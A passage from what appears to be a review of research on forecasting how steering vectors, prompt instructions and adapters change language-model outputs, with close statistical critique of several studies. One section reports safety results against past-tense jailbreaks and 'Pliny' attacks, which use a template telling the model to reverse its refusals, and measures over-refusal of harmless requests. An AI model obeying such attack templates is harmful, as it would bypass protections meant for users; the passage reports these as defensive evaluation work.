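| Comparison of steered and unsteered states only | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.72 |
| Vector length and steering strength only | 0.68 to 0.78 | 0.52 to 0.64 |

The bottom row matters most for interpreting the rest. For known concepts, one can predict much of the outcome without looking inside the model, because weak steering tends to fail, strong steering tends to ruin the text, and a vector's length probably identifies its concept well enough for the trees to memorise which strengths work. In Llama, the internal states added less than two points for these concepts. For new concepts, memorising doesn't help, and the internal states added 8 to 17 points. The gains on new concepts show that the early states contain general information about steering.

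A simpler method, a linear probe on a single steered state, could match SteerBoost on known concepts with the best choice of token and layer, but its macro-F1 fell by 9 to 13 points on new concepts.

SteerBoost is best at predicting ruined answers, identifying 87% to 93% of them. Its most common error is predicting that a successful answer will be under-steered, which happened for 20% to 37% of successes. The under-steered label covers both answers that didn't change and answers that moved away from the concept, so SteerBoost can't tell the two apart.

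The first two tokens accounted for over 75% of the trees' total feature importance. Any method that stops this early will miss later changes in the answer, such as the restarts that McKenzie and colleagues observed, though restarts were very rare in the smaller models they tested.

#### Using the forecast to choose a strength

Fan and colleagues used SteerBoost to search for a strength that works on a given prompt. It ranks all the strengths by their predicted chance of success, and the model writes full answers in that order until the judge accepts one. With up to 20 attempts, this found a working strength about 98% as often as trying every strength, while generating about 11% as many tokens. Much of that reduction comes from stopping at the first success. SteerBoost needed about 40% as many tokens as a search that also stops at the first success but starts at the weakest strength.

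A single token is sometimes enough to rule out a steering strength. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the steered and unsteered probabilities of the first token, which is 0 when they are identical and grows as they differ more. When the divergence reached 12, the output was too disrupted for the intended answer to appear. The divergence rose almost linearly with strength in most cases, so the method estimates the strength at which it would reach 12 and tries again at 80% of that strength. For example, if the divergence starts at 4 and rises by 0.5 per unit of strength, it reaches 12 at a strength of 16, and the next attempt uses 12.8, rounded down to 12. A low divergence doesn't mean that steering will succeed, so this test catches only over-steering, which is also the failure that SteerBoost identifies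 most easily.

### From the whole steered answer

*Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) uses two indicators that are easier to interpret than a set of decision trees. The first is the branching factor, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between. It equals the exponential of the entropy of the next-token probabilities. Four equally likely tokens give a branching factor of 4, while probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1.2.

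A rise in the branching factor can mean that steering has made new, relevant words possible, or that the model is close to choosing at random. The second indicator, the KL divergence between the model's token probabilities and the steering vector's, helps to distinguish these cases. Jafari and colleagues obtain the vector's probabilities by decoding it as if it were an activation, then measure the divergence before and after steering. If the divergence falls, the new words are ones that have high probability under the decoded vector.

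Jafari and colleagues give two examples in which Gemma-2 9B, steered towards Christianity in two ways, had nearly the same branching factor. The divergence from the vector's probabilities fell in one example, where the answer scored 0.22, and hardly changed in the other, where the answer scored 0.11. The score is a judge's rating of the concept multiplied by its rating of coherence, each from 0 to 1. They chose these examples to illustrate the point, so the examples don't show how often it holds.

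For a broader test, they steered two Gemma-2 models towards nine concepts, always using the prompt "I think". They trained a predictor on 70% of the experiments and tested it on the rest. It explained 47% of the variance in scores from GPT-4o-mini and 54% in scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Like SteerBoost, it predicts the results of individual experiments, but a test with only one prompt can't show whether the indicators work across prompts.

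The predictor's inputs included steering strength, and the reported figures don't separate its contribution from that of the indicators. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that the contribution of steering strength could be large. The predictor also used averages and other statistics over all 30 tokens of each answer, so it could make a forecast only after the answer was complete. In this form, the indicators could replace a judge, but the model would still have to generate the text.

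## Predicting the sign of each part of the response across models and adapters

Most of the predictors described so far forecast one number or one label. But an instruction that makes a model more honest may also make its answers longer, more evasive or badly formatted, and it would help to know about these side effects before using it. In *Order Is Not Control*, Seneque and colleagues took twelve measurements of each response and predicted whether each would rise, fall or stay the same.

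### What the researchers changed and what they held fixed

The paper covers language models and neural recordings from mice, worms and zebrafish, and it describes them all in the same physical terms. For language models, a "medium" is a model with or without an adapter, the "bath" is the decoding settings, and the "receiver" is the saved answer as scored under a rubric. "Sinks" are bad outcomes such as harmful content, evasion and broken formatting.

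Many of the interventions are prompt text. Seneque and colleagues add an instruction before the model answers, such as a short safety rule or a reminder about the required format, and compare the answer with what the model writes without it. They also test random control texts and changes to the decoding settings. In one example, a user asked how to test a security scanner using only dummy passwords. Gemma 3 1B, with an adapter attached, suggested, among other things, using real passwords. With a short safety text in the prompt, it wrote a checklist that used only dummy ones. The labels changed by +1 for the wanted outcome, −1 for harm, and 0 for evasion and format errors.

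In another example, a random control text changed Phi's answer to 17 + 28 from 46 to 45, so the researchers need controls of this kind. The labelling procedure used only the text of each answer, without the prompt or the intervention, and people then reviewed the labels. There is no measure of how often different reviewers would agree.

Results for prompt text may not carry over to steering vectors. Every layer of the model processes an instruction, and chat models are trained to follow instructions. A steering vector is added partway through the model and can produce activations that no prompt would.

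Seneque and colleagues trained the adapters in this study beforehand, froze them and treated each one as another material condition on which to test the same texts, so the adapters are not interventions either. They trained each adapter on a "constitution", a written set of principles. Two versions used editorial principles (the group works at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation), and another used principles in the style of the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. A control, the null-random adapter, went through the same training with a weak, underspecified constitution.

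The control adapter isn't neutral, and the other adapters don't always make answers safer. *ATLAS* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares two answers from Gemma to a prompt about abuse of government power. With an adapter trained on an informative constitution, the model supported a governor's request to delay elections and remove oversight. With the control adapter, it warned that the plan was probably illegal. The researchers picked this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such answers are.

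In the main test of *Order Is Not Control*, each of four material conditions had 1,536 samples and 18,432 response components, or 12 per sample. The appendix reporting the test doesn't name the conditions or the components. The conditions are probably four models without adapters (Gemma 3 1B, Phi-4 mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B), because these are the models the researchers compare elsewhere.

The components probably include the answer's length, the model's uncertainty and how far its internal state moved. Seneque and colleagues list all three as possible parts of a response, and treat the wanted outcome, harm, evasion and format as labels derived from it. If most of the twelve components are parts like these rather than derived labels, high accuracy is better evidence of predicting how an answer will change than of predicting whether it will improve.

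### How far the predictions beat simple guesses

Seneque and colleagues compare their accuracy with three baselines, counting zero as a third possible sign:

| | All components | Nonzero components |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions, range over the four conditions | 72.77% to 73.75% | 84.27% to 84.78% |
| Guesses based only on how often each sign occurs | 67.99% | not reported |
| Predictions made for the wrong action | 64.58% | 76.03% |
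| Predictions assigned to the wrong components | 64.77% | not reported |

Predicting signs from their frequencies alone gives 68% accuracy, so 68% is a better baseline than 50%. For example, if most interventions lengthen the answer, predicting "longer" every time will usually be right. The predictions beat this baseline by 4.8 to 5.8 percentage points, which means they make 15% to 18% fewer errors.

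The margin over predictions for the wrong action is larger, at 8.2 to 9.2 points on all components and 8.2 to 8.8 on nonzero ones. Knowing which intervention was used therefore does help. But predictions for a different intervention are still right about three quarters of the components that changed, so most of the 84% reflects what the interventions have in common. (These margins are approximate, because the baselines pool all four conditions and the accuracies don't.)

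Accuracy was almost the same in all four conditions. This suggests that the method works about equally well in each, but not that a predictor fitted to one model would work on another. The appendix doesn't report fitting the predictor on three conditions and testing it on the fourth.

### Weak points in the statistics

Seneque and colleagues report p-values below $10^{-300}$ for both kinds of accuracy. These can't come from a comparison with the 68% baseline, which would give a p-value of about $10^{-200}$ even with all four conditions pooled and every component treated as independent. They must come from a comparison with a lower baseline, probably 50%.

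The components of one sample are not independent. An instruction that makes an answer longer is likely to change several other measurements too. The reported 95% intervals extend about 0.6 points either side of each accuracy, the width expected from 18,432 independent components. If the 12 components of a sample always changed together, there would be only 1,536 independent observations, and the intervals would extend about 2.2 points. Several samples probably share a prompt, which would widen the intervals further. A five-point margin may well remain statistically significant after accounting for this dependence, but the reported p-values are not evidence that it does.

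A different problem with the 84% figure is that it covers only components that changed, and someone making a forecast doesn't know in advance which ones will. The predictor seems to be poor at telling which will change. Judging by the width of the intervals and by the control figures, about 85% of the components were nonzero. The predictor got 84.5% of those right, which accounts for about 72 of the roughly 73 percentage points of overall accuracy. That would mean it was right about only one in ten of the components that stayed the same. This is an estimate from rounded figures, and Seneque and colleagues don't report the number.

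They do report the predictor's accuracy at deciding whether a sample shows any effect, and it is 87.50% in all four conditions. One more correct answer among the 1,536 samples would have made it 87.57%, so the predictor must have been right on exactly 1,344 samples, or seven in eight, each time. Skill seems unlikely to produce the same count in every condition.

A base rate could explain this. In another analysis, Seneque and colleagues divide 6,144 rows (four times 1,536) by how much the response moved. Exactly 768 of them, or one in eight, count as having little movement. If the sign test used the same rows, one sample in eight had no effect, perhaps because the action was to change nothing. Always predicting an effect would then be right 87.5% of the time. This is an inference, but it fits the estimate above that the predictor rarely gets a zero right.

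### Most signs right, the important one wrong

A forecast can get most of the signs right and still be wrong about the one that matters. Suppose a developer adds a warning to the prompt to get more honest answers, but it makes the model evasive instead:

| | Honest answers | Harm | Evasion | Format errors | Length | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual response | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.1 | −40 | +0.2 |
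| Predicted sign | + | − | + | − | − | + |

Five of the six signs (83%) are right, which is close to the reported accuracy on nonzero components. But a developer who relied on the forecast would get fewer honest answers.

Seneque and colleagues say that they predict the direction of movement, not whether an answer reaches its target. Their analysis of 6,144 rows supports this distinction. 65% of answers had the wanted outcome in rows where the response moved a lot, compared with 62% in rows where it hardly moved.

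Even a perfect forecast of every sign can miss what matters. The researchers tested one instruction at two strengths and measured the change from no instruction:

| | Strength 1.0 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted outcome | +0.078 | +0.031 |
| Harm | −0.005 | −0.221 |
| Format errors | +0.120 | +0.266 |
| Effort, roughly in tokens | +2.2 | +41.7 |

Each of the four components has the same sign at both strengths, so a sign predictor would give identical forecasts for the two. The stronger version reduces harm much more, but it gives less than half the gain in the wanted outcome and adds more than twice as many format errors. Choosing between them requires knowing the size of each change and how much each component matters to the user.

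The order of two instructions also matters. Swapping them changed at least one component in 75% to 83% of cases, mostly format, harm, evasion or effort. The wanted outcome usually stayed the same, so someone who tracked only that outcome would conclude that order makes little difference.

### The same interventions on different models and adapters

The adapters matter because they change how the model responds to the same texts. In one experiment, a fixed rule estimated the state of the model's unaided answer and then chose which text to add, if any. (How well such rules choose is a separate question.) Seneque and colleagues scored each answer by rewarding the wanted outcome and subtracting penalties for harm, evasion, format errors and effort. The changes from adding no text were:

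| Model or adapter | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Gemma, null-random adapter | +0.380 |
| Gemma, no adapter | +0.128 |
| Qwen | +0.063 |
| Llama | +0.062 |
| Gemma, NIST-style adapter | −0.002 |
| Phi | −0.081 |
| Gemma, second editorial adapter, earlier in training | −0.092 |
| Gemma, second editorial adapter, later in training | −0.100 |
| Gemma, standard editorial adapter | −0.225 |

The average of the nine is +0.015, which is also the paper's overall result. On average, then, the rule does slightly more good than harm, but all of the gain comes from the null-random adapter. Without it, the average would be −0.031.

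The individual signs are less certain. There were 504 cases, so each row probably covers 56. Judging by the intervals Seneque and colleagues give for larger groups, an average over 56 cases is uncertain by at least 0.2 in either direction. The gain for the null-random adapter is probably real, and so is its gap from the standard editorial adapter, but the signs in the middle of the table could easily be noise.

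The null-random adapter may have gained the most because it had the most room to improve. In a separate comparison, the standard editorial adapter outperformed it by 0.453. An adapter can also change the baseline substantially on its own. In one set of tests, attaching an editorial adapter to Gemma raised the share of answers with the wanted outcome from 20.5% to 48.3% and cut format errors from 62.5% to 24.6%. With a better baseline, the same instruction may have fewer bad answers to fix and more good ones to damage.

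#### Combinations in which the sign changes

Seneque and colleagues also divided their data into cells, each covering one combination of conditions, and classified the effect in each cell:

| Effect in the cell | Cells | Rows | Rows per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean improvement | 1,146 | 22,810 | 20 |
| Changes sign | 706 | 56,212 | 80 |
| Little response, or nothing left to improve | 2,587 | 27,273 | 11 |
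| Mixed or unresolved | 1,262 | 24,873 | 20 |
| Improvement with side effects | 49 | 1,700 | 35 |
| Pushed too far | 37 | 759 | 21 |

Only a fifth of the cells show a clean improvement. Cells in which the sign changes make up 12% of the total but hold 42% of the rows. Sample size could partly explain this, because a cell with 80 rows has more chances to contain both increases and decreases than a cell with 20. Some of the cells that look clean might therefore show sign changes with more data.

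#### Decoding settings

The response also depends on the decoding settings. Across more than a million rows, the share of answers with the wanted outcome varied by up to 24 percentage points between settings, the overall score by 14 and the response measure by 10. When the researchers shuffled the settings among the rows, the differences were between 1.2 and 8.3 points. The effect on the wanted outcome is therefore far larger than chance would produce, but the effect on the response measure is only a little larger. A forecast made at one sampling temperature may fail at another, even with the same model and prompt.

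#### Similar cases in other studies

Like *Order Is Not Control*, *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) provides evidence that prompt text can have opposite effects on different models. It measured how adding adjectives to a prompt changed performance. Formal words such as "academic" helped OpenAI's o3 the most, while important groups of adjectives had the opposite effect in gpt-4o-mini, also from OpenAI. DeepSeek-R1 reacted about ten times as strongly as the other models, and Phi-3 hardly reacted to most of the adjectives.

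Steering vectors also depend on how the model was trained. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), steering a fine-tuned model towards one behaviour also brought out a second, untargeted one. When the researchers rebuilt the vector from the same responses in Qwen3.5-9B without that fine-tuning, the second behaviour stayed at 0% at every layer and strength they tried. A forecast of side effects based on the original model would have missed the second behaviour.

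An adapter can also change the output without changing the response to an intervention. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tested whether models report states that researchers inject into their activations. With one adapter attached, Qwen2.5-7B answered "a pattern with no emotional character" in every condition, including a sham one. The response to the injection is therefore zero, but comparing this output with that of the model without the adapter would wrongly suggest a response.

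### Steering methods tested on many models

Four conditions are too few to show how responses vary between models in general. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies of those methods had used only a handful of models.

Two of the methods try to replace worked examples in the prompt. A function vector is built from the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with ten examples, such as countries and their capitals. The researchers add it to a prompt that has no examples. A task vector is an activation from a prompt with five examples, which they use to replace the activation at one layer. If the method works, the model should do about as well as it does with five examples in the prompt. The table shows how many combinations of model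 and task passed each level of that accuracy:

| | 50% of it | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures use the best layer for each combination, so choosing a layer in advance would probably give worse results. Some failures may also occur because the usual way of building the vector doesn't suit the model. For countries and capitals in Mistral 7B, the function vector had no real effect until it included 128 attention heads, about 10% of the total, and it kept improving up to 512.

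With the third method, DoLa, the sign of the effect can vary too. DoLa favours tokens that become more likely between an earlier layer and the last. With the best settings for each of ten models, it raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, in two models, left it unchanged in five and lowered it in three. Pythia 6.9B gained 3 percentage points on this test but lost 3 on FACTOR, another test of factual accuracy, so the sign can depend on the test even within a single model. Most of these changes are small, however, and the study's main finding is that the methods often don't help, not that they often have the opposite effect.

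Da Silva and colleagues looked for features of the models that would explain the differences, including the number of layers and heads, the vocabulary size and the type of attention, but found no clear pattern. The further training that turns a base model into a chat model tended to make function vectors work better and task vectors work worse, even though the two methods are quite similar. For now, researchers can't predict how a model will respond from its specifications and have to test it by steering it.

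This is consistent with the nearly equal accuracies that Seneque and colleagues found, because a predictor that has data on how each model responds can be about equally accurate on all of them, even if the models respond very differently. Predicting the response of a model it has no data on is harder.

Within one type of steering, some regularities hold only in some cases. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered seven model variants between languages and found that steering towards English was more stable than steering away from it. Experiments with Chinese and Spanish did not show the same pattern, and the effects also varied with the model and its size.

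### When the adapter is the intervention

Constitutions can also be used to train adapters meant to change behaviour directly. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, used Claude Opus 5 to write about 18,000 documents that illustrate the principles in Claude's constitution. They wrote a similar number from a control handbook about careful work, which contains no ethics. They trained one low-rank adapter on each set, then made a difference adapter by subtracting the control adapter from the constitution adapter to remove what they had in common, such as writing style.

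They did the same with gated vectors. A gated vector is a steering vector whose strength depends on the activation it is added to, so it can be strong on one token and absent on the next.

The table shows the changes in Qwen3.5-4B in percentage points, as ranges over three training runs. Positive numbers are improvements. Past-tense attacks ask how people did something harmful in the past, and Pliny attacks use a template that tells the model to reverse its refusals. In the leak test, the model acts as an email assistant that could leak embarrassing information.

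| | Control adapter | Control gated vector | Difference adapter | Difference gated vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense attacks resisted | +18.6 to +24.0 | −15.7 to −11.5 | +16.7 to +31.0 | +15.5 to +29.2 |
| Pliny attacks resisted | −44.0 to −36.5 | −39.4 to −36.9 | +54.4 to +56.2 | +12.2 to +51.4 |
| Leaks avoided | −4.8 to −0.1 | +19.1 to +27.8 | +33.1 to +38.9 | +34.6 to +38.5 |
| Harmless requests answered | −7.8 to −1.2 | +0.6 to +2.4 | −34.6 to −7.1 | −31.5 to −11.3 |
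| Coding tasks passed | −12.8 to −3.4 | −10.2 to −7.2 | −21.9 to −18.6 | −10.4 to −6.3 |

The control adapter made the model better at resisting one attack and much worse at resisting another, so no single number could describe its effect on safety. Lowet and Kurzeja trained the control adapter and the control gated vector on the same documents, but the two had opposite effects on past-tense attacks in all three runs. Knowing the model and the training data would therefore not have been enough to predict the sign of either effect.

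#### Reversing an intervention without reversing its effect

Reversing the sign of the control adapters and vectors did not reverse their harmful effects. When Lowet and Kurzeja applied them at a strength of −1, the model again became easier to attack and more willing to comply, much as it had at +1.

This is possible because the response also contains terms that grow with the square of the strength:

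$$\Delta R(\lambda) \approx a\lambda + b\lambda^2$$

Reversing the intervention changes the sign of the first term but not of the second. If resistance to attacks fell by 40 points at +1 and by 30 at −1, then $a$ would be −5 and $b$ would be −35. Nearly all of the damage would come from disturbing the model in either direction. Lowet and Kurzeja give a similar explanation, based on other researchers' finding that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

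The result also means that one can't predict a combined effect by adding up the separate effects. Subtracting the control adapter on its own is harmful, but subtracting it from the constitution adapter made the model better at resisting multi-turn attacks, probably because the subtraction cancels a disturbance that both adapters share.

Reversing some vectors does change their effect. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that weak steering sometimes improved Gemma-2-2B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When the researchers reversed the vectors, some of those gains disappeared or became losses. The first term seems large enough to matter in these cases, so it would be unsafe to assume that reversal will or won't change a vector's effect without testing both signs.

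#### Differences between training runs and between models

The difference adapters and gated vectors improved resistance to attacks in every run, but their side effects were less consistent. On OR-Bench, which consists of harmless requests that sound harmful, the difference gated vector changed the share of requests answered by +8.3, −8.5 and −18.8 points in the three runs. The random seed for these vectors controlled little more than the order of the training documents. A predictor that used only the model, the method and the training data would give the same forecast for all three runs, so it would get at least one sign wrong.

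The main effect carried over to other models fairly well. Lowet and Kurzeja trained most of their adapters on base models and then attached them to the chat versions without further training. This worked about as well as training on the chat version, except against multi-turn attacks, where training on the chat version was better. Results for Llama, Gemma and Nemotron models generally agreed with those for Qwen, though the effects were smaller and more variable. Lowet and Kurzeja trained only one version for each of these models, so some of the differences between them could come from variation between training runs.

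Against multi-turn attacks, the difference adapters and the difference gated vectors each improved resistance by 30 points on average, compared with 8 for an ordinary refusal vector. The adapters' lead over the ordinary vector therefore doesn't show that adapters work better than vectors in general. The ordinary vector came from a small set of harmful and harmless prompts, while the others came from tens of millions of tokens of written examples. It seems likely that much of the advantage comes from the training data, and perhaps from letting the push vary with the input, which both the adapters and the gated vectors do.

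## What the accuracy of a held-out observer measures

Seneque and colleagues tested both predicting what an intervention will do and choosing one, which good predictions should help with. Their observers predicted outcomes with more than 90% accuracy, but the policies they tested on held-out cases never found an intervention worth making.

An observer estimates something about the model, such as whether an intervention will have an effect, without changing the model. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do, including doing nothing. One can turn an observer into a policy by using it to predict the result of each option and choosing the best, but this works only if the observer can distinguish between the options in that particular case.

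### Observability and controllability

Control engineers have treated these as separate problems since 1960, when Rudolf Kalman's *On the General Theory of Control Systems* defined them. Kalman describes a system by its state, the smallest list of numbers from which one can predict its future behaviour. Inputs act on the state, and outputs are the quantities one can measure. A state is controllable if some input brings it to zero in a finite time. A quantity that depends linearly on the state is observable if one can calculate its exact value from the outputs over a finite time. A control law, Kalman's term for a policy, sets the input from the state or from past outputs.

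A system can have one property without the other. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, gives the example of a circuit in which one voltage drives an inductor and a capacitor side by side. If $x_1$ is the magnetic flux in the inductor and $x_2$ the charge on the capacitor, then with matched components and suitable units

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -k x_1 + u, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -k x_2 + u, \qquad y = k(x_1 - x_2) + u$$

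where $u$ is the voltage, $y$ the measured current and $k$ a constant. The voltage pushes both variables equally, so it can't change the difference between them, which fades at its own rate. But the current depends on that difference, so anyone who knows the voltage can read it exactly. The sum of the two variables has the opposite properties. The voltage changes it, but the current carries no trace of it.

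Kalman also proved that a system is completely controllable exactly when its "dual" is completely observable. The dual is a different system, with the inputs and outputs exchanged, so being able to observe a system doesn't imply being able to control that same system. Language models aren't linear, so these theorems don't apply to them directly, but the circuit shows that one can read a quantity perfectly and have no influence on it.

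### The observer test

Seneque and colleagues began with 2,560 rows of data on how models' internal states changed under intervention. They assigned the rows to training or testing in groups, using a hash function, which turns each group's identifier into a fixed but arbitrary number. The observers could not use the outcome labels as inputs, and predicted both whether an intervention had an effect and a set of "target" labels, which concern the wanted outcome and the best result available in hindsight.

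| | Whether there was an effect | Target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 14,200 | 5,680 |
| Accuracy | 93.57% | 91.74% |
| 95% interval | 93.16% to 93.96% | 91.00% to 92.43% |
| AUC | 0.907 | 0.880 |
| Brier score | 0.055 | 0.069 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better.

The test rows were new, so the observers can't have scored this well just by memorising the answers to their training rows. But an observer can get a high score in several other ways without knowing much about how a particular prompt will respond.

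#### Base rates

If 90% of interventions have an effect, always predicting an effect is 90% accurate. Seneque and colleagues don't give the base rates for this test, so it is unclear how much of the 93.57% accuracy reflects skill. They give a base rate for a smaller test, with 28 answers per model. The task was to distinguish answers that were already good from answers that an intervention might still improve. For Qwen, the predictions were right for 24 of the 28 answers, the same number that always choosing the more common category would have got right.

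A constant guess gets an AUC of 0.5 whatever the base rate, so the observers' higher AUC shows that they learned something. But they may have learned only to tell which experimental condition each row came from.

#### Metadata that identify the condition

Suppose an intervention has an effect on 92% of prompts in one model and 8% in another, and both models get the same number of prompts. A predictor whose only input is the model's identity will predict an effect for every prompt in the first model and for none in the second. Its accuracy is 92% and its AUC is 0.92, close to the reported figures, but it can't distinguish between prompts given to the same model.

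Something like this probably explains much of the result. In an appendix table, Seneque and colleagues write that the increment specific to hidden states and scores is "bounded relative to metadata structure". Measurements of the model's internal state added only a limited amount, which they don't quantify, to what the observers could predict from descriptive data about each row, such as the model it came from. This limit matters more than the p-values below $10^{-300}$ beside it, because it means that 93.57% does not measure how much activations reveal about an intervention's effect.

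In the four shuffle controls, the researchers shuffled the outcome labels, shuffled the group identifiers, replaced the scores with random numbers, and gave rows the hidden-state measurements of other rows. Only the last control isolates the contribution of the hidden states. If accuracy hardly falls when the measurements come from the wrong row, most of the observers' accuracy came from the metadata. Shuffling the outcomes breaks their link with both the metadata and the hidden states, so a fall in accuracy would show only that the observers had learned something.

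In another analysis in the same paper, observers that used hidden states, logits and effort predicted changes in the response, such as its length and entropy, better than observers that used only metadata. The average improvement was 0.51 and the largest was 0.85, on a scale that the paper doesn't explain. This seems to favour internal measurements, but the researchers took them by rerunning the model on finished answers, so the observers may have been measuring the length and uncertainty of existing text. Harm, format errors and the wanted outcome hardly varied in this data, so the analysis can't show whether the observers predict improvement.

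#### Repeated evaluations

The 14,200 evaluations come from at most 2,560 rows, so each row appears at least five or six times on average. As in the test of component signs, the reported interval of 0.4 points either side of the accuracy treats all the evaluations as independent. With 2,560 independent cases, the interval would be about 0.9 points either side, or about 2.1 points if only a fifth of the rows were in the test set. This is a smaller problem than the metadata, because even the widest of these intervals stays above 91%.

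### Related cases on both sides of a split

Keeping groups of rows together was the right precaution, but how much it helps depends on what each group contains. If the same prompt appears in several groups, perhaps once for each model, an observer can learn during training that responses to this prompt are easy to influence, then recognise the prompt in the test. Seneque and colleagues don't say whether their groups prevent this.

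Held-out accuracy can be much too high when test cases are closely related to training cases. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects such an error in its earlier version. A linear probe predicted from a model's activations which of two replies a person had preferred. Each pair of replies produced one row with the difference $\Delta$ between their activations and another with $-\Delta$ and the opposite label. The earlier version split the data by row, so one row of a pair could be in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe's score for a row is $w\cdot\Delta$, and $w\cdot(-\Delta) = -w\cdot\Delta$, so a probe that had fitted one row was automatically right about the other. Its accuracy fell from 84.5% to 61.5% after corrections, mainly keeping both rows of each pair on the same side of the split.

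Leakage can also push accuracy below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports that accuracy at one layer was 0.244 because test rows had near-copies with the opposite label in the training set. Splitting the data by example raised accuracy to 0.56.

Leakage between training and test data can even produce near-perfect scores when there should be no real difference to detect. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a control test with two models fine-tuned on random splits of data unrelated to honesty. A probe for the adapters' "fingerprint" had an AUC close to 1 because averaging activations over short or formulaic answers had produced near-duplicates, some of which were in both the probe's training and test sets.

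The size of the error depends on the predictor as well as the data. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested methods for detecting wrong answers to questions about scientists. With Llama, a small neural network had an AUC of 0.904 when the questions were split at random, but 0.765 when all questions about the same person stayed on the same side of the split. Another method's AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.908.

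Differences between groups can also shrink. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), 97.6% of the validation traces shared a problem with a training trace when the data were split by reasoning trace. Splitting by problem instead reduced the difference between two categories of trace from 0.085 to 0.037.

Grouping sometimes changes almost nothing. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compared grouped and ungrouped splits for detecting errors in five models, and the AUCs differed by no more than 0.003. A result from an ungrouped split may therefore still hold, but someone has to run the grouped split to find out. Kirin recommends splitting by whatever unit generated the rows, then checking that no unit appears on both sides.

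Even with a clean split, held-out accuracy can mislead when the same shortcut works in both the training and test data. Kirin found this problem in another predictor of human preference, which the earlier version had tested only with the preferred reply first. The predictor was right for 94.9% of pairs in that order and 19.2% in the reverse order, because it had mostly learned to favour the first reply. Scoring each pair in both orders gave an accuracy of 64.7%.

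In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) used a probe on the activations of a robot-control model to estimate how much of a task remained, with an $R^2$ of 0.95. To check for a shortcut, they changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, and left the images alone. The estimate hardly changed, so the probe was probably relying on the images and not the instruction. The researchers call success on cases like the training data "weak decodability", and reserve "strong decodability" for probes that also respond correctly when the relevant input changes.

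### Which split supports which claim

A held-out result supports a claim only about the kind of thing that was held out:

| New in the test | What high accuracy supports | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The predictor works on other prompts for the same behaviours, models and interventions | Whether it has memorised which behaviours or models respond |
| Concepts or behaviours | It has learned something general about steering | Whether that holds in other models |
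| Models | Some of what it learned is common to several models | Concepts that no one has measured on any model |
| Interventions | It can forecast the effect of a vector or instruction that no one has tried | Whether it can pick the best one for a given prompt |

These claims can differ a lot in strength even for one predictor. SteerBoost lost about 8 points of macro-F1 on new concepts with difference-of-means vectors, and less with probe vectors. Fan and colleagues also tested it on a new type of intervention by training it on one kind of vector and testing it on the other, in both directions. They removed vector length and steering strength from its inputs because these depend heavily on the method. The predictions kept part of their accuracy, though the test covered only one small Qwen model.

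*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tests prediction across models. It scores each concept by how well the concept lines up with the model's output. Scores computed in Gemma had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the size of steering effects in Qwen 7B and 0.88 in Llama 8B. This is good evidence that one can use a smaller model to decide which concepts are worth steering in a larger one, but not evidence about the right steering strength, the side effects or the results on individual prompts.

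The observer test by Seneque and colleagues belongs in the first row of the table at most, because it held out groups of data rows, and the same models and interventions probably appeared in both training and testing.

### When predictions had to guide action

Seneque and colleagues also tested whether a policy could pick useful interventions in advance. Each block of their data contained a model's answers to the same situation under several actions, including doing nothing. In 253 of 1,248 blocks, some action did better than doing nothing. They fitted policies on some of the blocks and tested them on the other 516, of which 104 contained a useful action. The policies selected doing nothing in all 516 blocks, so they missed all 104 opportunities.

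These choices are fairly accurate as predictions, but they lead to the same outcome as having no policy. Always predicting "no useful action" is right for 995 of the 1,248 blocks (79.7%) and 412 of the 516 held-out blocks (79.8%).

A second set of tests gave the same result, although useful actions were more common. They existed in 341 of 1,008 blocks, including 85 of the 312 held-out blocks, and the policies captured none of those 85. The threshold for acting was not the only problem, because when the researchers adjusted the thresholds and rankings, the policies either captured some opportunities but pushed other answers too far, or still did nothing.

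#### How many of the opportunities were real

Some of the missed opportunities may have been luck. Suppose that every option, including doing nothing, gives a good answer 80% of the time at random. In a block with eight options, doing nothing would fail 20% of the time, and at least one of the other seven would almost always succeed in those cases. About 20% of blocks would then appear to contain a useful action, even though no policy could beat doing nothing. The share in the first set of tests was 20.3%.

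This doesn't show that the real opportunities were all luck. Testing that would require repeating each apparently useful action with new random draws to see whether it still beats doing nothing. Until then, 0 out of 104 is clear evidence that the policies didn't work, but weaker evidence that a better policy could have worked.

#### The gap between the policy and hindsight

The fixed rule described earlier, which estimated the state of the unaided answer before choosing a text to add, was less timid. Over 504 cases its average score was −0.025, compared with −0.040 for adding nothing. Choosing the best action in hindsight would have scored 0.669. The gap between the rule and hindsight was therefore 0.694, and the rule achieved about 2% of the possible improvement. (The hindsight figure also benefits from luck, so the gap that a policy could close is smaller.)

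The rule picked the best action in a third of cases. That may be no better than never intervening, since doing nothing was best in 80 of 120 cases in another of the paper's tests.

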